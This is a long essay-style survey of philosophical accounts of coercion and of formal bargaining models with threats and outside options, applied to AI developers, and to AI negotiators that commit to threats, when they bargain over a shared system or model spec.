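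Monopolies are a less clear case. In one example, P quietly buys up all the penicillin and offers some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. In another, an accident destroys all the penicillin in the world except P's, and P charges the same price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that P coerces the patient in the first example but only exploits them in the second, although the patient has the same choices in both. A firm that cornered the supply of AI chips would be in P's position in the first example.

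Plea offers are a more complicated case. One prosecutor believes there is a strong case against a suspect for trafficking heroin, files that charge, and only then thinks of offering a plea to simple possession in exchange for evidence against the suspect's accomplices. Another has a weak case on both charges, knows the suspect doesn't realise how weak, and files the trafficking charge to frighten the suspect into pleading guilty to possession. Both prosecutors have taken away what the suspect most wanted, which was to face no charge, but only the second prosecutor's offer seems coercive to Zimmerman.

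They differ in intention, since only the bluffer filed the charge to make the suspect vulnerable to the offer. Zimmerman therefore thinks at least some cases need a fifth condition, that P blocked the better alternative in order to weaken Q's position. He says he doesn't know whether all cases do.

The added condition resembles Nozick's test for a warning, which depends on what the speaker would do if they had nothing to gain from the listener. It would matter a lot between AI developers, because much of what they do to compete also weakens potential partners. A developer might buy a small company because it needs the company's software, or because a future partner depends on that software and will have to bargain without it. The purchase worsens the partner's fallback by the same amount either way. If intention is necessary, only a purchase meant to weaken the partner can make a later offer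 coercive, and outsiders will often have trouble proving the developer's motive.

### Exploitation without coercion

Some philosophers would say that the innocent factory owner also coerces the worker, by taking advantage of someone with nowhere else to go. Zimmerman considers three reasons for this view. The first is that a storm could strand the worker as effectively as a kidnapper. That is true, but it shows only that the worker is unfree, and the dispute is about whether an employer made them unfree. The second is that a drowning swimmer's promise to hand over their life savings is probably void whether the rescuer pushed them in or just happened to be passing. But a promise can be void because it is grossly exploitative, even if nobody coerced the person who made it. The third is that failing to help may be as bad as doing harm. If so, the innocent owner may be as much to blame as the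 kidnapper, but for exploitation rather than coercion.

In his later reply to critics, Zimmerman gives a rough measure of exploitation. P exploits Q only if P gets much more from the exchange than the minimum P would have accepted, and Q gets hardly more than Q's minimum.

Nash's formula gives the parties equal gains over their fallbacks, so by this measure neither exploits the other, even if A has lowered B's fallback. A fair-looking division of the gains is therefore no evidence that the fallbacks came about innocently. Unlike Nash's formula, Zimmerman's account distinguishes a B in debt from a B facing sabotage, because it depends on what A did to B's prospects.

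The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument over coercive offers may be partly about words. If an employer keeps people on an island by stopping them from building boats, one could say that the employer coerces them by interfering with the boats and merely profits from that interference by offering them jobs. This description might be more useful to a regulator watching two AI developers because it focuses on the interference, which could be worth stopping even if the developers never reached an agreement.

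The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Joan McGregor's account, on which the origin of unequal bargaining power does not matter. The stronger party coerces the weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and of its own influence over whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil. Both island employers would seem to meet these conditions. The conditions would also apply to a developer whose partner had become dependent on it through bad luck, provided the harm at stake was serious enough.

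### The $10,000 teaching job

Alexander soon objected, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), that Zimmerman's account made almost everything coercive, because an employer always prevents its staff from having something they would like better. His example is an offer of $10,000 a week to teach classes. The teacher would much rather write cheques on the employer's bank account and not teach, but the employer actively prevents this, so the job offer is coercive on Zimmerman's account. The same reasoning applies to the innocent factory owner, who stops the stranded worker from seizing the deed to the factory.

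To avoid this, Zimmerman needs to distinguish preventing someone from having a thing from merely not providing it. Alexander thought there were only three ways to do so. The first is to count only acts as preventing, not omissions, but the innocent owner does act, for example by guarding the safe. The second is to say that owners who keep what is rightfully theirs aren't preventing anything, but that brings rights back into the definition. The third is to imagine the world without the owner. The owner prevents the worker from having the better situation if the worker would have had it in that world, and merely fails to provide it if it depends on something that would not exist without the owner, such as a factory the owner built.

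This last test doesn't rely on rights, but Alexander thought its results were strange. Nobody made the land, so anyone who occupies land that someone else could have used prevents that person from having it. If two people divide an island's natural resources evenly, each prevents the other from having the whole, and any job offer one makes to the other may be coercive. Every economic system has to allocate scarce resources, so Alexander concluded that wage offers would often be coercive under capitalism and socialism alike.

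Zimmerman replied in the same issue of the journal that he had a stronger kind of prevention in mind. It requires P to stop Q from acting, alone or with others, to produce or obtain the better situation, and merely stopping Q from taking what P has isn't enough. If the stranded worker starts to build a boat from unclaimed materials on the beach and the innocent owner sends people to smash it, that owner is now coercing the worker as well. The same is true if the owner sees the worker's plan and quickly buys up everything that could make a boat. An employer who protects its bank account isn't interfering with anything the teacher could do independently.

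Zimmerman also answered that better offers are less likely to be coercive. Whether an offer is coercive depends on whether Q would strongly prefer to try for the alternative, given the chance of failure. Someone earning $10,000 a week is unlikely to give that up for a remote chance of owning all of society's wealth.

Zimmerman accepts that monopoly causes trouble for the stronger condition. If P already has all the penicillin, P can keep it from Q only by refusing to hand it over or by stopping Q from taking it, and neither is supposed to count as prevention. He therefore looks at how P became a monopolist. P prevents Q from getting penicillin if P acted earlier to acquire the whole supply, but not if someone gave it to P or an accident destroyed the rest.

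He also extended the condition to some refusals to trade. For example, a factory owner might be about to sell, learn that the buyers are workers who want to run the factory as a cooperative, and cancel the sale to discourage others from doing the same. Zimmerman counts this as prevention because the owner would have gone through with the sale in the normal course of events. By the same reasoning, a developer that normally licenses its model to anyone who pays would be preventing a partner's escape if it refused that partner a licence in order to keep it in negotiations.

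The reply removes the absurd examples and also gives an answer in the dispute between the publishers and the developer. If the publishers merely refuse access to their own archives, they aren't stopping the developer from producing anything, so they don't coerce it, whoever is right about copyright. The answer would change if they had bought every comparable archive to leave the developer without a substitute, or if they normally licensed the material and made an exception to keep the developer dependent.

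But Zimmerman's point about good offers has an odd consequence for bargaining. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. A has a fallback worth 20, and B could build its own system worth 40. The Nash formula gives A 40 and B 60. If A blocks B's project before the talks, B's fallback drops to 20 and the formula gives each of them 50.

| | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
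| B can build its own system | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A has blocked B's system | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

B's 50 is more than the 40 it would get from its own system, so B would not leave the deal to build one even if it could. By that comparison the offer isn't coercive, even though A gained 10 units by interfering. But it is coercive if B's lost alternative includes the chance to bargain with a working project behind it, which was worth 60. Zimmerman's definition leaves open which comparison to make. Applying the prevention condition alone, without asking whether the final offer was good, would better keep such interference from influencing an alignment target.

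### The stolen car

Zimmerman reports another objection in a footnote, from an editor at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which published the 1981 paper. In the editor's example, Q needs a car to earn a living, saves and borrows to buy one, and drives it for years until P steals it. P then offers to return it if Q will do a moderately disagreeable task. In a variation, Q instead stole the car from P, who has many. Years later P finds it, takes it back and makes Q the same offer.

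P affects Q's prospects in the same way in both versions. Q had a car and a living, P took the car, and now Q can have it back only on P's terms. The only important difference is who owned the car. If the offer is coercive when P is a thief but not when P is the owner, rights seem to belong in the definition of coercion after all.

Zimmerman agreed that the thief's offer is coercive but wasn't sure about the owner's. He argued that even if people feel sure the owner isn't coercing anyone, that wouldn't settle the question. If his account explains why coercion is wrong better than its rivals do, we may have to give up a few intuitions that conflict with it, though not too many.

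Zimmerman could also say that the owner coerces Q and is justified in doing so, since he claims only that coercion is wrong other things being equal. That is consistent, but it doesn't help much in deciding which fallbacks should count. Suppose B secretly copied A's model weights and built its business on them. A gets a court to make B delete them, then offers B a licence in return for more influence over a system they will share. Under Zimmerman's conditions, this may count as the same kind of case as one in which A destroyed weights that B had trained itself. Few people would want to treat the two cases alike when setting B's fallback, because the copied weights were A's.

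The stronger prevention condition from the reply to Alexander doesn't remove the difficulty. It distinguishes getting something independently from taking it from someone else, so we need to know what belongs to whom. If physical possession is enough, the car counts as Q's after years of use, even though Q stole it. If possession isn't enough, we have to ask about rights again. When nobody disputes ownership, this hardly matters, and we can use the account to describe what A did to B in terms both would accept.

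### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

Alexander's test of imagining the world without one party resembles an earlier proposal by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in the essay "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973). *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a set of teaching notes on the essay, says Frankfurt thought Nozick's "normal course of events" was too unstable to serve as a baseline, since it turns a merchant's price rise into a threat. Frankfurt instead compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened, a standard known as the subtraction baseline. Without the merchant there would be no goods to buy, so a high price is still an offer.

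Whether A has made a threat or an offer depends on what we subtract. In the earlier example of withheld data, if we subtract only A's proposal, the data keeps coming and B's fallback stays at 20, so A has made a threat. If we subtract everything A has ever done for B, B never received any data and its fallback is 0, so A has made an offer.

Zimmerman raises a related problem about wages. In a perfectly competitive labour market, taking away one employer's offer makes no difference to a worker, who can get the same wage from another employer. Taking away all such offers could make a large difference if workers would then have organised production differently. The same problem would arise if every leading AI developer demanded the same concession from a small country in return for access to its systems. No single developer's demand would leave the country worse off than it would be without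 that demand, but the practice as a whole might.

Frankfurt thought that refusing someone a benefit can also be a threat if the proposer has the recipient in their power. The teaching notes give three conditions for this: the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and must meet an unfair or improper demand to get it. The case of the drug dealer who will supply an addict only in return for a beating meets all three.

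Zimmerman calls Frankfurt's full account moralized because of its condition about price. Frankfurt wrote that a butcher who raises prices makes no threat as long as he isn't taking improper advantage of a customer. To apply this condition, we need to know what would be improper, and the condition implies that P can't coerce Q this way without wronging Q. Zimmerman's counterexample is the college donor from the previous section, who coerces the college while doing nothing wrong.

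Frankfurt also held that a threat coerces someone only if it arouses a desire they can't control, as when a person with a pathological terror of bees will do anything to avoid a sting. Someone who calmly decides that their wallet isn't worth a beating has acted under duress but, on his view, is still responsible for the choice. He thought it makes no difference to the victim's freedom whether the danger comes from a person or from nature. A traveller who must take the right-hand path to avoid an avalanche is equally free whether someone on the hill would start it or the snow would fall anyway.

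Frankfurt's view is nearly the opposite of Zimmerman's, which depends on who is responsible for the danger. The two were asking different questions, because Frankfurt mainly wanted to know when a person is to blame for giving in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few others have made an overpowering desire a requirement for coercion. Companies and governments would rarely meet that requirement, because they usually have time to weigh a threat and take advice.

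### Anderson's enforcement approach

Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) starts with the person making the proposal, whereas Zimmerman and Frankfurt start with its recipient. He thinks that philosophers since Nozick have treated coercion as a kind of pressure on the will, and that an older tradition was closer to the truth. On that view, to coerce people is to use power over them to determine what they will or, more often, won't do. The clearest examples are killing, injuring, shackling and imprisoning, which stop a person from doing almost anything. Threats to do these things get their force from the same power. Anderson treats a prisoner in a locked cell as a central case of coercion, but Nozick's conditions don't cover it because nobody has made the prisoner a proposal.

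This approach also needs a baseline less. In an earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Anderson compares a gunman with the owner of a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, who asks a desperate collector for an exorbitant price. We need a baseline to tell the cases apart if we look only at the person who has to pay, but we can also distinguish them by looking at the person making the demand, since only one has a gun. We can then ask how much damage the gunman could do and how likely he is to do it.

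The coercer must have built up this power or be drawing on an existing inequality that isn't the victim's fault. Anderson contrasts finding someone in a deep hole with digging the hole and pushing them in, much as Zimmerman contrasts the two factory owners. Economic power can count too, because one firm, or a few acting together, may be able to cut someone off from food, land, banking or work, and so from most of what they might want to do. If many suppliers compete, a refusal to trade is usually just an inconvenience.

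Anderson describes the core of the account as non-moralized, because we can recognise violence meant to constrain someone without asking whether it is justified. Armed self-defence can therefore be both coercive and acceptable. He allows that moral judgments come in elsewhere. For example, a kidnapper has direct power over a child but not over the parents, and Anderson explains how the threat constrains the parents by pointing to their duty to protect the child. Deciding whether a victim's weakness is their own fault also seems to need a moral judgment.

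The main limitation of Anderson's account for bargaining is that it focuses on power that constrains people broadly. A threat to ruin one product might cost a large developer a lot of money but leave it free to do nearly everything else. Anderson might not call that threat coercive, but it would still lower the developer's fallback, and so its share of any agreement.

Anderson's account is more helpful on whether to believe a threat. Suppose Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Nozick's conditions cover only whether Jones thinks paying makes the damage less likely. Anderson asks why Jones can't put the car in a garage, whether Jones could retaliate, whether the police or courts would step in, and what Smith would gain by going through with it. Once Jones has refused, smashing the car may only get Smith into trouble.

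The same doubt applies to the sabotage example, which assumed that B believed A's threat. Sabotage would leave A 5 units worse off, and A would bear that loss after the talks had failed, when B could no longer concede anything. Anderson gives two likely reasons why someone might still carry out such a threat. States and mafias make threats regularly and need people to believe the next one. Robbers can often take by force what the victim won't hand over, though with more effort. A company that bargains once over one AI system may have neither reason. And if the company would profit from the sabotage itself, perhaps by gaining B's customers, it has a motive to go ahead even after B has given in.

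## How threats and outside options change a bargain in formal models

Nash's 1953 model assumes that both parties can commit to their threats before they negotiate, so it does not address whether A would really sabotage B. The parties choose their fallbacks knowing that the choice will affect how they divide the gains, whereas the 1950 model took the fallbacks as given.

### Choosing a fallback to win the bargain

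In the model, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. Nash called these commitments threats, though the term also covers harmless plans, such as building a separate system. Both parties then demand a share at the same time. If there is enough to meet both demands, each gets what it asked for. If not, both carry out their commitments.

The second stage on its own has too many solutions. If A demands 90 of the 100 units, B can do no better than ask for the other 10, and the same is true of any other split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe how Nash solved this problem by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Asking for a little more then carries a small risk of losing the deal, and a party with a lot to gain will be more careful. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands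 approach the Nash split.

Both parties can foresee that split when they choose their commitments. With transferable value, a party's share is half the total plus half the gap between its own fallback payoff and the other's. The commitments don't change the total, so each party chooses the one that shifts this gap as far as possible in its own favour. The choice of threats is therefore zero-sum, even though both parties gain from an agreement. Nash showed that every equilibrium (a pair of commitments that neither party would want to change alone) leads to the same agreement.

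In the sabotage example, A therefore commits to sabotage, which puts its fallback 20 units above B's. Now suppose B can do the same to A, with the same loss to itself. If both commit, each fallback drops from 20 to −10. The fallbacks are equal again, so A and B split the 100 units evenly. Neither has gained anything, but a failed negotiation would now leave them 60 units worse off in total than if neither had committed.

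### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a formula for the result, called the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) value. It splits any two-person game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. A player's value is the best average the two can reach, plus the most that player can guarantee itself in the competitive part, which may be negative.

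Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day, each vendor chooses between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the first vendor took the beach and the second took the airport, they would earn $680 together, an average of $340 each. In the competitive part, both choose the beach, and half the difference between their earnings is $100. Adding this to the average for the first vendor and subtracting it for the second gives values of $440 and $240. To reach these values, the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160.

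Both vendors in this example would go to the beach without a deal, so neither threatens to do anything they wouldn't do anyway. Kalai and Kalai note that this is a coincidence. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor (2022), describes a player who gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option adds $1,000 to the gap between the fallbacks, so the first player can demand $500 for not using it. Players who expect to bargain this way have a reason to keep inventing worse things to do to each other, even if they never intend to do them.

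The CoCo value rests on five axioms, and Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that gaining an extra action can never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom from the point of view of an arbiter, who should reward people for revealing what they can do, or at least not punish them, because a new option might raise the total payoff. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, we might pay to avoid a harm that the other side had no power to prevent, but refuse to pay if the other side could choose not to inflict it.

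This result would be hard to avoid by switching to another established solution. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that all the major solutions with variable threats agree when two players have full information and can transfer value. One of these is Howard Raiffa's 1953 arbitration solution, which doesn't require anyone to make a threat. The arbiter imagines what the two sides could do to each other, then chooses an outcome that is better for both. An AI developer that asked a neutral arbiter to set the terms of a shared system could therefore still lose 10 units because its partner is capable of sabotage.

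A bargain in which the fallback is a threat can leave a party worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which two players would get 3 each by acting independently. The second player can also take an action that cuts the first player's payoff to −3 while lowering its own by only 1. With that action as the fallback, Nash's rule gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player would prefer the original 3, but if it refuses the deal, it gets −3.

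The same thing happens with the 100 units if the sabotage is severe enough. If B would lose 85 units to sabotage instead of 25, its fallback is −65 and its share of the bargain is 10, less than the 20 it would have had with no negotiations and no sabotage.

### When leaving is an empty threat

Nash's bargainers each make one final demand, but in most negotiations a party that dislikes an offer can make a counter-offer, which changes the value of being able to leave. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one model, and because the talks might break down in the other. Each model has only one equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. When the pressure to settle becomes very small, the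 outcome approaches the Nash solution, but the fallback in that solution is not always what a party would get by walking away.

Suppose each round of delay shrinks the value of the 100 units by 1%, and the parties earn nothing while they negotiate. B will accept A's offer if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making the next offer. If the party making an offer keeps *x*, the other must get 0.99*x*, so *x* is 100/1.99, or about 50.25. As the rounds get shorter, the small advantage of going first shrinks toward zero and each side's share approaches 50.

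Now suppose that A, after refusing an offer, can leave and build its own system. If that system is worth 40, A would rather stay and collect about 50. B knows this, so it can ignore the rival system, and the split remains 50–50. If the system is worth 60, A would leave unless B matched it, so A gets 60 and B gets 40, which is still more than the 20 B would have alone.

Economists call this the outside option principle. An option to leave makes no difference unless it beats what its holder would get by staying, and if it does, the holder gets the value of the option and nothing more. If it is true of both parties, they don't reach an agreement. A's share in the two kinds of model is:

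| What A can do if it leaves | A's share under the Nash split | A's share with alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special (worth 20) | 50 | 50 |
| Build a rival worth 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Build a rival worth 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Sabotage B and keep 15 | 60 | 50 |

The threat of sabotage doesn't improve A's deal, for the same reason that the weaker rival system doesn't. A would get 50 by staying and only 15 by leaving to carry out the sabotage, so B doesn't need to offer A more to prevent it.

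In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) describes a thief, Jake, who steals a million dollars and bargains over a bribe with the corrupt policeman who catches him. If the policeman reports Jake, Jake loses the money and faces a penalty, while the policeman gets nothing. Muthoo concludes that the bribe will be half a million dollars however severe the penalty is, because the policeman would always rather take the half million than report the crime. In Nash's 1953 model, the penalty would raise the bribe if the policeman could commit to reporting Jake. If Jake regarded the penalty as equivalent to losing another $600,000, the bribe would be $800,000.

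Which model fits depends partly on why the parties want to settle. If they mainly want to avoid delay, the outside option principle applies. But if an outside event might end the talks at any moment, the split fully reflects what each party would have afterwards, even if that is too little to make anyone leave voluntarily. In one of Muthoo's examples, two firms bargain over a new technology that a third firm may be about to make obsolete. AI developers could easily be in that position. A rival system worth 40 would then raise A's share to 60 after all, because A might be forced to fall back on it.

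The principle also leaves out what the parties can do to each other while they are still bargaining. Muthoo uses the term "inside option" for what a party receives while the disagreement continues, such as a seller's pleasure in living in a house that hasn't sold yet. In a strike, as Binmore and colleagues point out, the relevant fallback is what the union and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. A developer that can disrupt its partner's work throughout the talks with little harm to itself may therefore gain from doing so, even though a threat to leave and do the same damage would be empty.

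Small changes in the rules matter too. The principle assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a party can instead make an offer and leave as soon as the other refuses, as in a quick deal over the phone, there are several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes the offer is final. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had used another model and reached very different conclusions about outside options. The principle is therefore a result about one common way of negotiating, and experimenters have since tested whether people follow it.

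### What makes a threat credible

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay about preventing threats that could cause large-scale harm, describes two people with $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If she could bind herself to press it if Bob refused, the Nash split would give her $4,750 of his money. If she can't, pressing the button after he refuses would only make her $500 poorer, so Bob has good reason to refuse.

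Nash's threats therefore have to be commitments, which Binmore and colleagues define as actions that limit a party's later choices in a way it can't undo. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people find such commitments very hard to make. They can more often arrange to lose something if they back down. Muthoo quotes Schelling's example of union leaders who tell their members that the firm can afford $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. If the leaders would then lose their jobs by accepting $1.60, the firm may have to pay the $2. A government can likewise gain from being less free to compromise if it stirs up public opinion before a trade negotiation.

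Both sides may commit themselves to incompatible demands. Two governments that have each promised their voters the same piece of land may be unable to settle, even though both would prefer a compromise to a war. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, as Binmore and colleagues describe it, a larger penalty for backing down doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely, even though it might be expected to discourage rash commitments.

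A threat can also be credible because the parties will meet again. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extended Nash's analysis to repeated games in which the parties can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in a single encounter. The legal scholar Elhauge makes a related point about "contrived" threats, which are threats to do something the person would never have done if no threat had been possible. Such threats can still be credible, because making one can change whether the person carries it out. For example, a company that has publicly promised retaliation may lose more by doing nothing than if it had never mentioned it.

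### Commitments between AI negotiators

AI systems may be able to commit themselves in ways that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published in June by the Center on Long-Term Risk, models how they might use that ability. The AIs might bargain over the model spec of a successor AI, the document that specifies how the new system should behave, in which case they would be negotiating over an alignment target.

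In the bargaining phase, two agents, Alice and Bob, each report a demand and a policy for what to do if the talks fail. That policy might be to leave the disputed resource alone or to start a conflict, so ordinary alternatives and threats are the same kind of choice in the model. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If the demands are incompatible, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each agent carries out its policy.

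Most of the strategy comes before the bargaining phase, when each agent can commit to limits on the program that will negotiate for it. The program can respond to what it learns about the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it holds out for at least half and fights if they disagree. With a program like this, Alice doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and yielding to whoever commits first.

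Several methods could make such commitments believable. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, might let Bob check that Alice will do what she has promised. An agent might hand later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. Developers might also write strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model spec that outsiders can audit. The same methods could support a promise to retaliate or a promise never to give in to retaliation.

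The result can depend on which side commits first and whether the other side knows about it. In the sabotage example, suppose A's agent proves that it will sabotage B unless A gets 60 units. If B's agent hasn't committed to anything, it should accept 40. If B's agent has already proved that it will refuse anything below 50, A's agent can only lose by making its commitment, because carrying it out would leave A with 15 instead of 50. If both agents commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the talks fail, and A gets 15 and B gets −5.

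For this reason an agent may prefer not to know what the other has done. DiGiovanni suggests that Alice might avoid learning about Bob's commitments until she can make her own. Bob would then gain nothing from an early, aggressive commitment, because it couldn't influence her. But Bob might do the same, and then neither could adjust to the other.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. Some of these assumptions probably make threats look more powerful than they would be in practice, since a threat that B can't verify may have no effect on B. But unlike Nash, DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, so they may misjudge each other and end up fighting. Nobody ever carries out a threat in Nash's model because both sides correctly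 foresee the agreement.

### Braithwaite's musicians and Rawls's objection

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used the same kind of reasoning as the models above to say what bargainers should do, rather than what they would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, his 1954 lecture was the first formal use of game theory by a professional philosopher on a problem of ethics. In the published version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), Braithwaite arbitrates between two neighbours, a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter. According to a review in The Spectator (1955), their house is so badly soundproofed that each can hear anything louder than conversation, and both have only the same hour free each day. Braithwaite asks how to divide the playing time fairly while giving them as much satisfaction as possible.

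Braithwaite found his solution using the geometry of a parabola, with an algebraic version in an appendix. The solution gives the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 that go to the pianist. The trumpeter gets more evenings because he prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while the pianist prefers silence. If they can't agree and both play, the pianist suffers more.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that Braithwaite's analysis of the case lacked a morally acceptable starting point. The trumpeter's greater tolerance for noise gives him a threat advantage, but Rawls denied that this could entitle him to more evenings.

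Rawls later extended the objection beyond threats. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes him as saying that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He lists political power, wealth and natural talents alongside threat advantage. Applied to AI, this would exclude much more than sabotage. A company's ability to build a rival system usually depends on wealth and talent, so it could not shape the agreement either. But Rawls was writing about principles for the basic structure of society, its main political and economic institutions. The objection therefore applies most directly to an AI system powerful enough to affect those institutions, and hardly at all to a customer-service bot shared by two firms.

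One reply to Rawls is that people keep their power even after an arbiter decides to ignore it. A reader commenting on Diffractor's post suggested that the fallback should be what would actually happen if the talks failed, because the parties would then prefer the agreement to a breakdown. The reader also noted that this fallback is hard to measure, since nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent.

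The reply is strong when A's rival system is worth 60. If the arbiter ignores that system and awards A 50, A will leave. B then gets 20 units, when it could have had 40 by conceding more, so the rule hurts the party it was supposed to protect. The reply is much weaker for sabotage. If the arbiter ignores A's threat and awards A 50, A has no reason to reject that and get 15 instead. Ignoring the threat would lead to a breakdown only if A had already bound itself to carry it out.

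Excluding threats doesn't guarantee a stable agreement when there are more than two parties. In another example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, three players acting separately would get 5, 5 and 15. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with only 5. They aren't trying to hurt the third player, who happened to benefit when they acted separately. If the third player's fallback is 15, a stable agreement must give that player at least 15 and the others at least 8 each, which no available outcome does. The paper suggests a lower fallback, based on the worst the others might do to a player while pursuing efficient deals of their own, which is 5 for the third player. This rules out actions taken only to cause harm, but it lets the other two gain from their ability to leave together.

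## Bargaining rules designed to ignore threats

Philosophers and game theorists have proposed several other ways to stop threats from improving a party's terms without also ignoring its real alternatives. Each is a rule about which fallbacks should count. The Nash split needs such a rule because it gives the same answer in very different cases. If A and B have 100 units to divide and fallbacks of 20 each, any of these abilities raises A's share from 50 to 60:

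| What A can do if the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's Nash share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a rival AI system | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Stop supplying data to B | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Sabotage B at a loss | 15 | −5 | 60 |
| Sabotage B at a profit | 25 | 5 | 60 |

In the last case, which is new, A earns 5 units from the sabotage, perhaps by picking up B's customers, and B loses 15. Most people would probably want a rule that gives A 60 for the rival system and only 50 for either kind of sabotage. There is less agreement about the data.

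### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain among people who each pursue their own interests. He thought a fair bargain couldn't start from gains that people had made at one another's expense, so he rejected two starting points that other theorists had used. The economist James Buchanan's was what people would have if they all preyed on one another and defended themselves. Harsanyi's was the threat point, where each side carries out its most effective threat.

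His alternative was a condition he called the proviso, adapted from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids people from improving their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?* that the other person's situation is compared with what they could expect in your absence. Making them worse off than that can break the proviso, but merely failing to help them does not.

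Without A, B would have 20 units. Both kinds of sabotage push B below 20 to get A a better deal. Gauthier's proviso rules this out, so B's fallback returns to 20 in both cases and A gets 50. The rival system leaves B with 20, so A keeps 60. A also gets 60 when it withholds data, because B would never have had the data without A. Frankfurt's subtraction baseline left open how much of A's past help to subtract, but Gauthier subtracts all of it.

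A rival system that also hurts B is harder to classify. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, repeats Gauthier's example of a person who dumps waste in a river and harms a neighbour downstream. If they have no other dealings, the polluter hasn't broken the proviso, because the polluter would be just as well off if the neighbour didn't exist. In an earlier example, A's rival system was worth 40 to A but cut B's fallback from 20 to 10, and A's share rose to 65. Building that system is like dumping the waste, since it would be worth 40 to A with or without B. But A and B are bargaining with each other, and A gets the last 5 units only because the system lowers B's fallback. On the most natural reading, the proviso would restore B's fallback to 20 and leave A with 60.

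### Masters and slaves

Gauthier also had to explain why a party strong enough to profit from threats would accept the proviso. He argued that people won't willingly keep a bargain that rests on coercion. Suppose masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to keep working for them. Both sides would gain, because the masters could stop paying for guards and the slaves would no longer be beaten. But once freed, the slaves would have no reason to keep the promise, since the masters give them nothing for their work except an end to the violence. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), one of a series of blog posts on the book, quotes Gauthier making the same point about a person whose goods someone has seized. That person may have to accept a deal, "but I will not voluntarily comply."

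The masters could threaten to bring slavery back. Gauthier considered a similar threat in Buchanan's theory, where people keep their bargain because they fear a return to predation. According to Torek, Gauthier replied that the threat is unreal because nobody would benefit from going back. People who kept such bargains would also encourage others to prey on them before the next negotiation. Similarly, if AI developer A won 10 extra units by threatening sabotage, developer B would have a good reason to break the agreement as soon as it had secured its servers.

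Gauthier's argument is weakest when the stronger side could easily go back to using force, and he accepted this. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, he thought that a group with much better technology may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them, so the proviso applies only between equals. The post adds that a government seems to be in the same position towards its citizens. A small country bargaining with the owner of a far more capable AI system would get little help from Gauthier's argument, although it might need protection more than anyone.

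Torek also thinks the proviso protects people less than Gauthier believed. Suppose a farmer grows corn on a fertile field that a neighbour would otherwise have used, and the neighbour has to make do with poorer land. The proviso allows the neighbour to take some of the corn, even though this makes the farmer worse off, as long as the neighbour ends up no better off than they would have been without the farmer. Similarly, if AI developer A built its rival system with scarce chips that developer B would otherwise have bought, the proviso might allow B to take some of what A produced with them.

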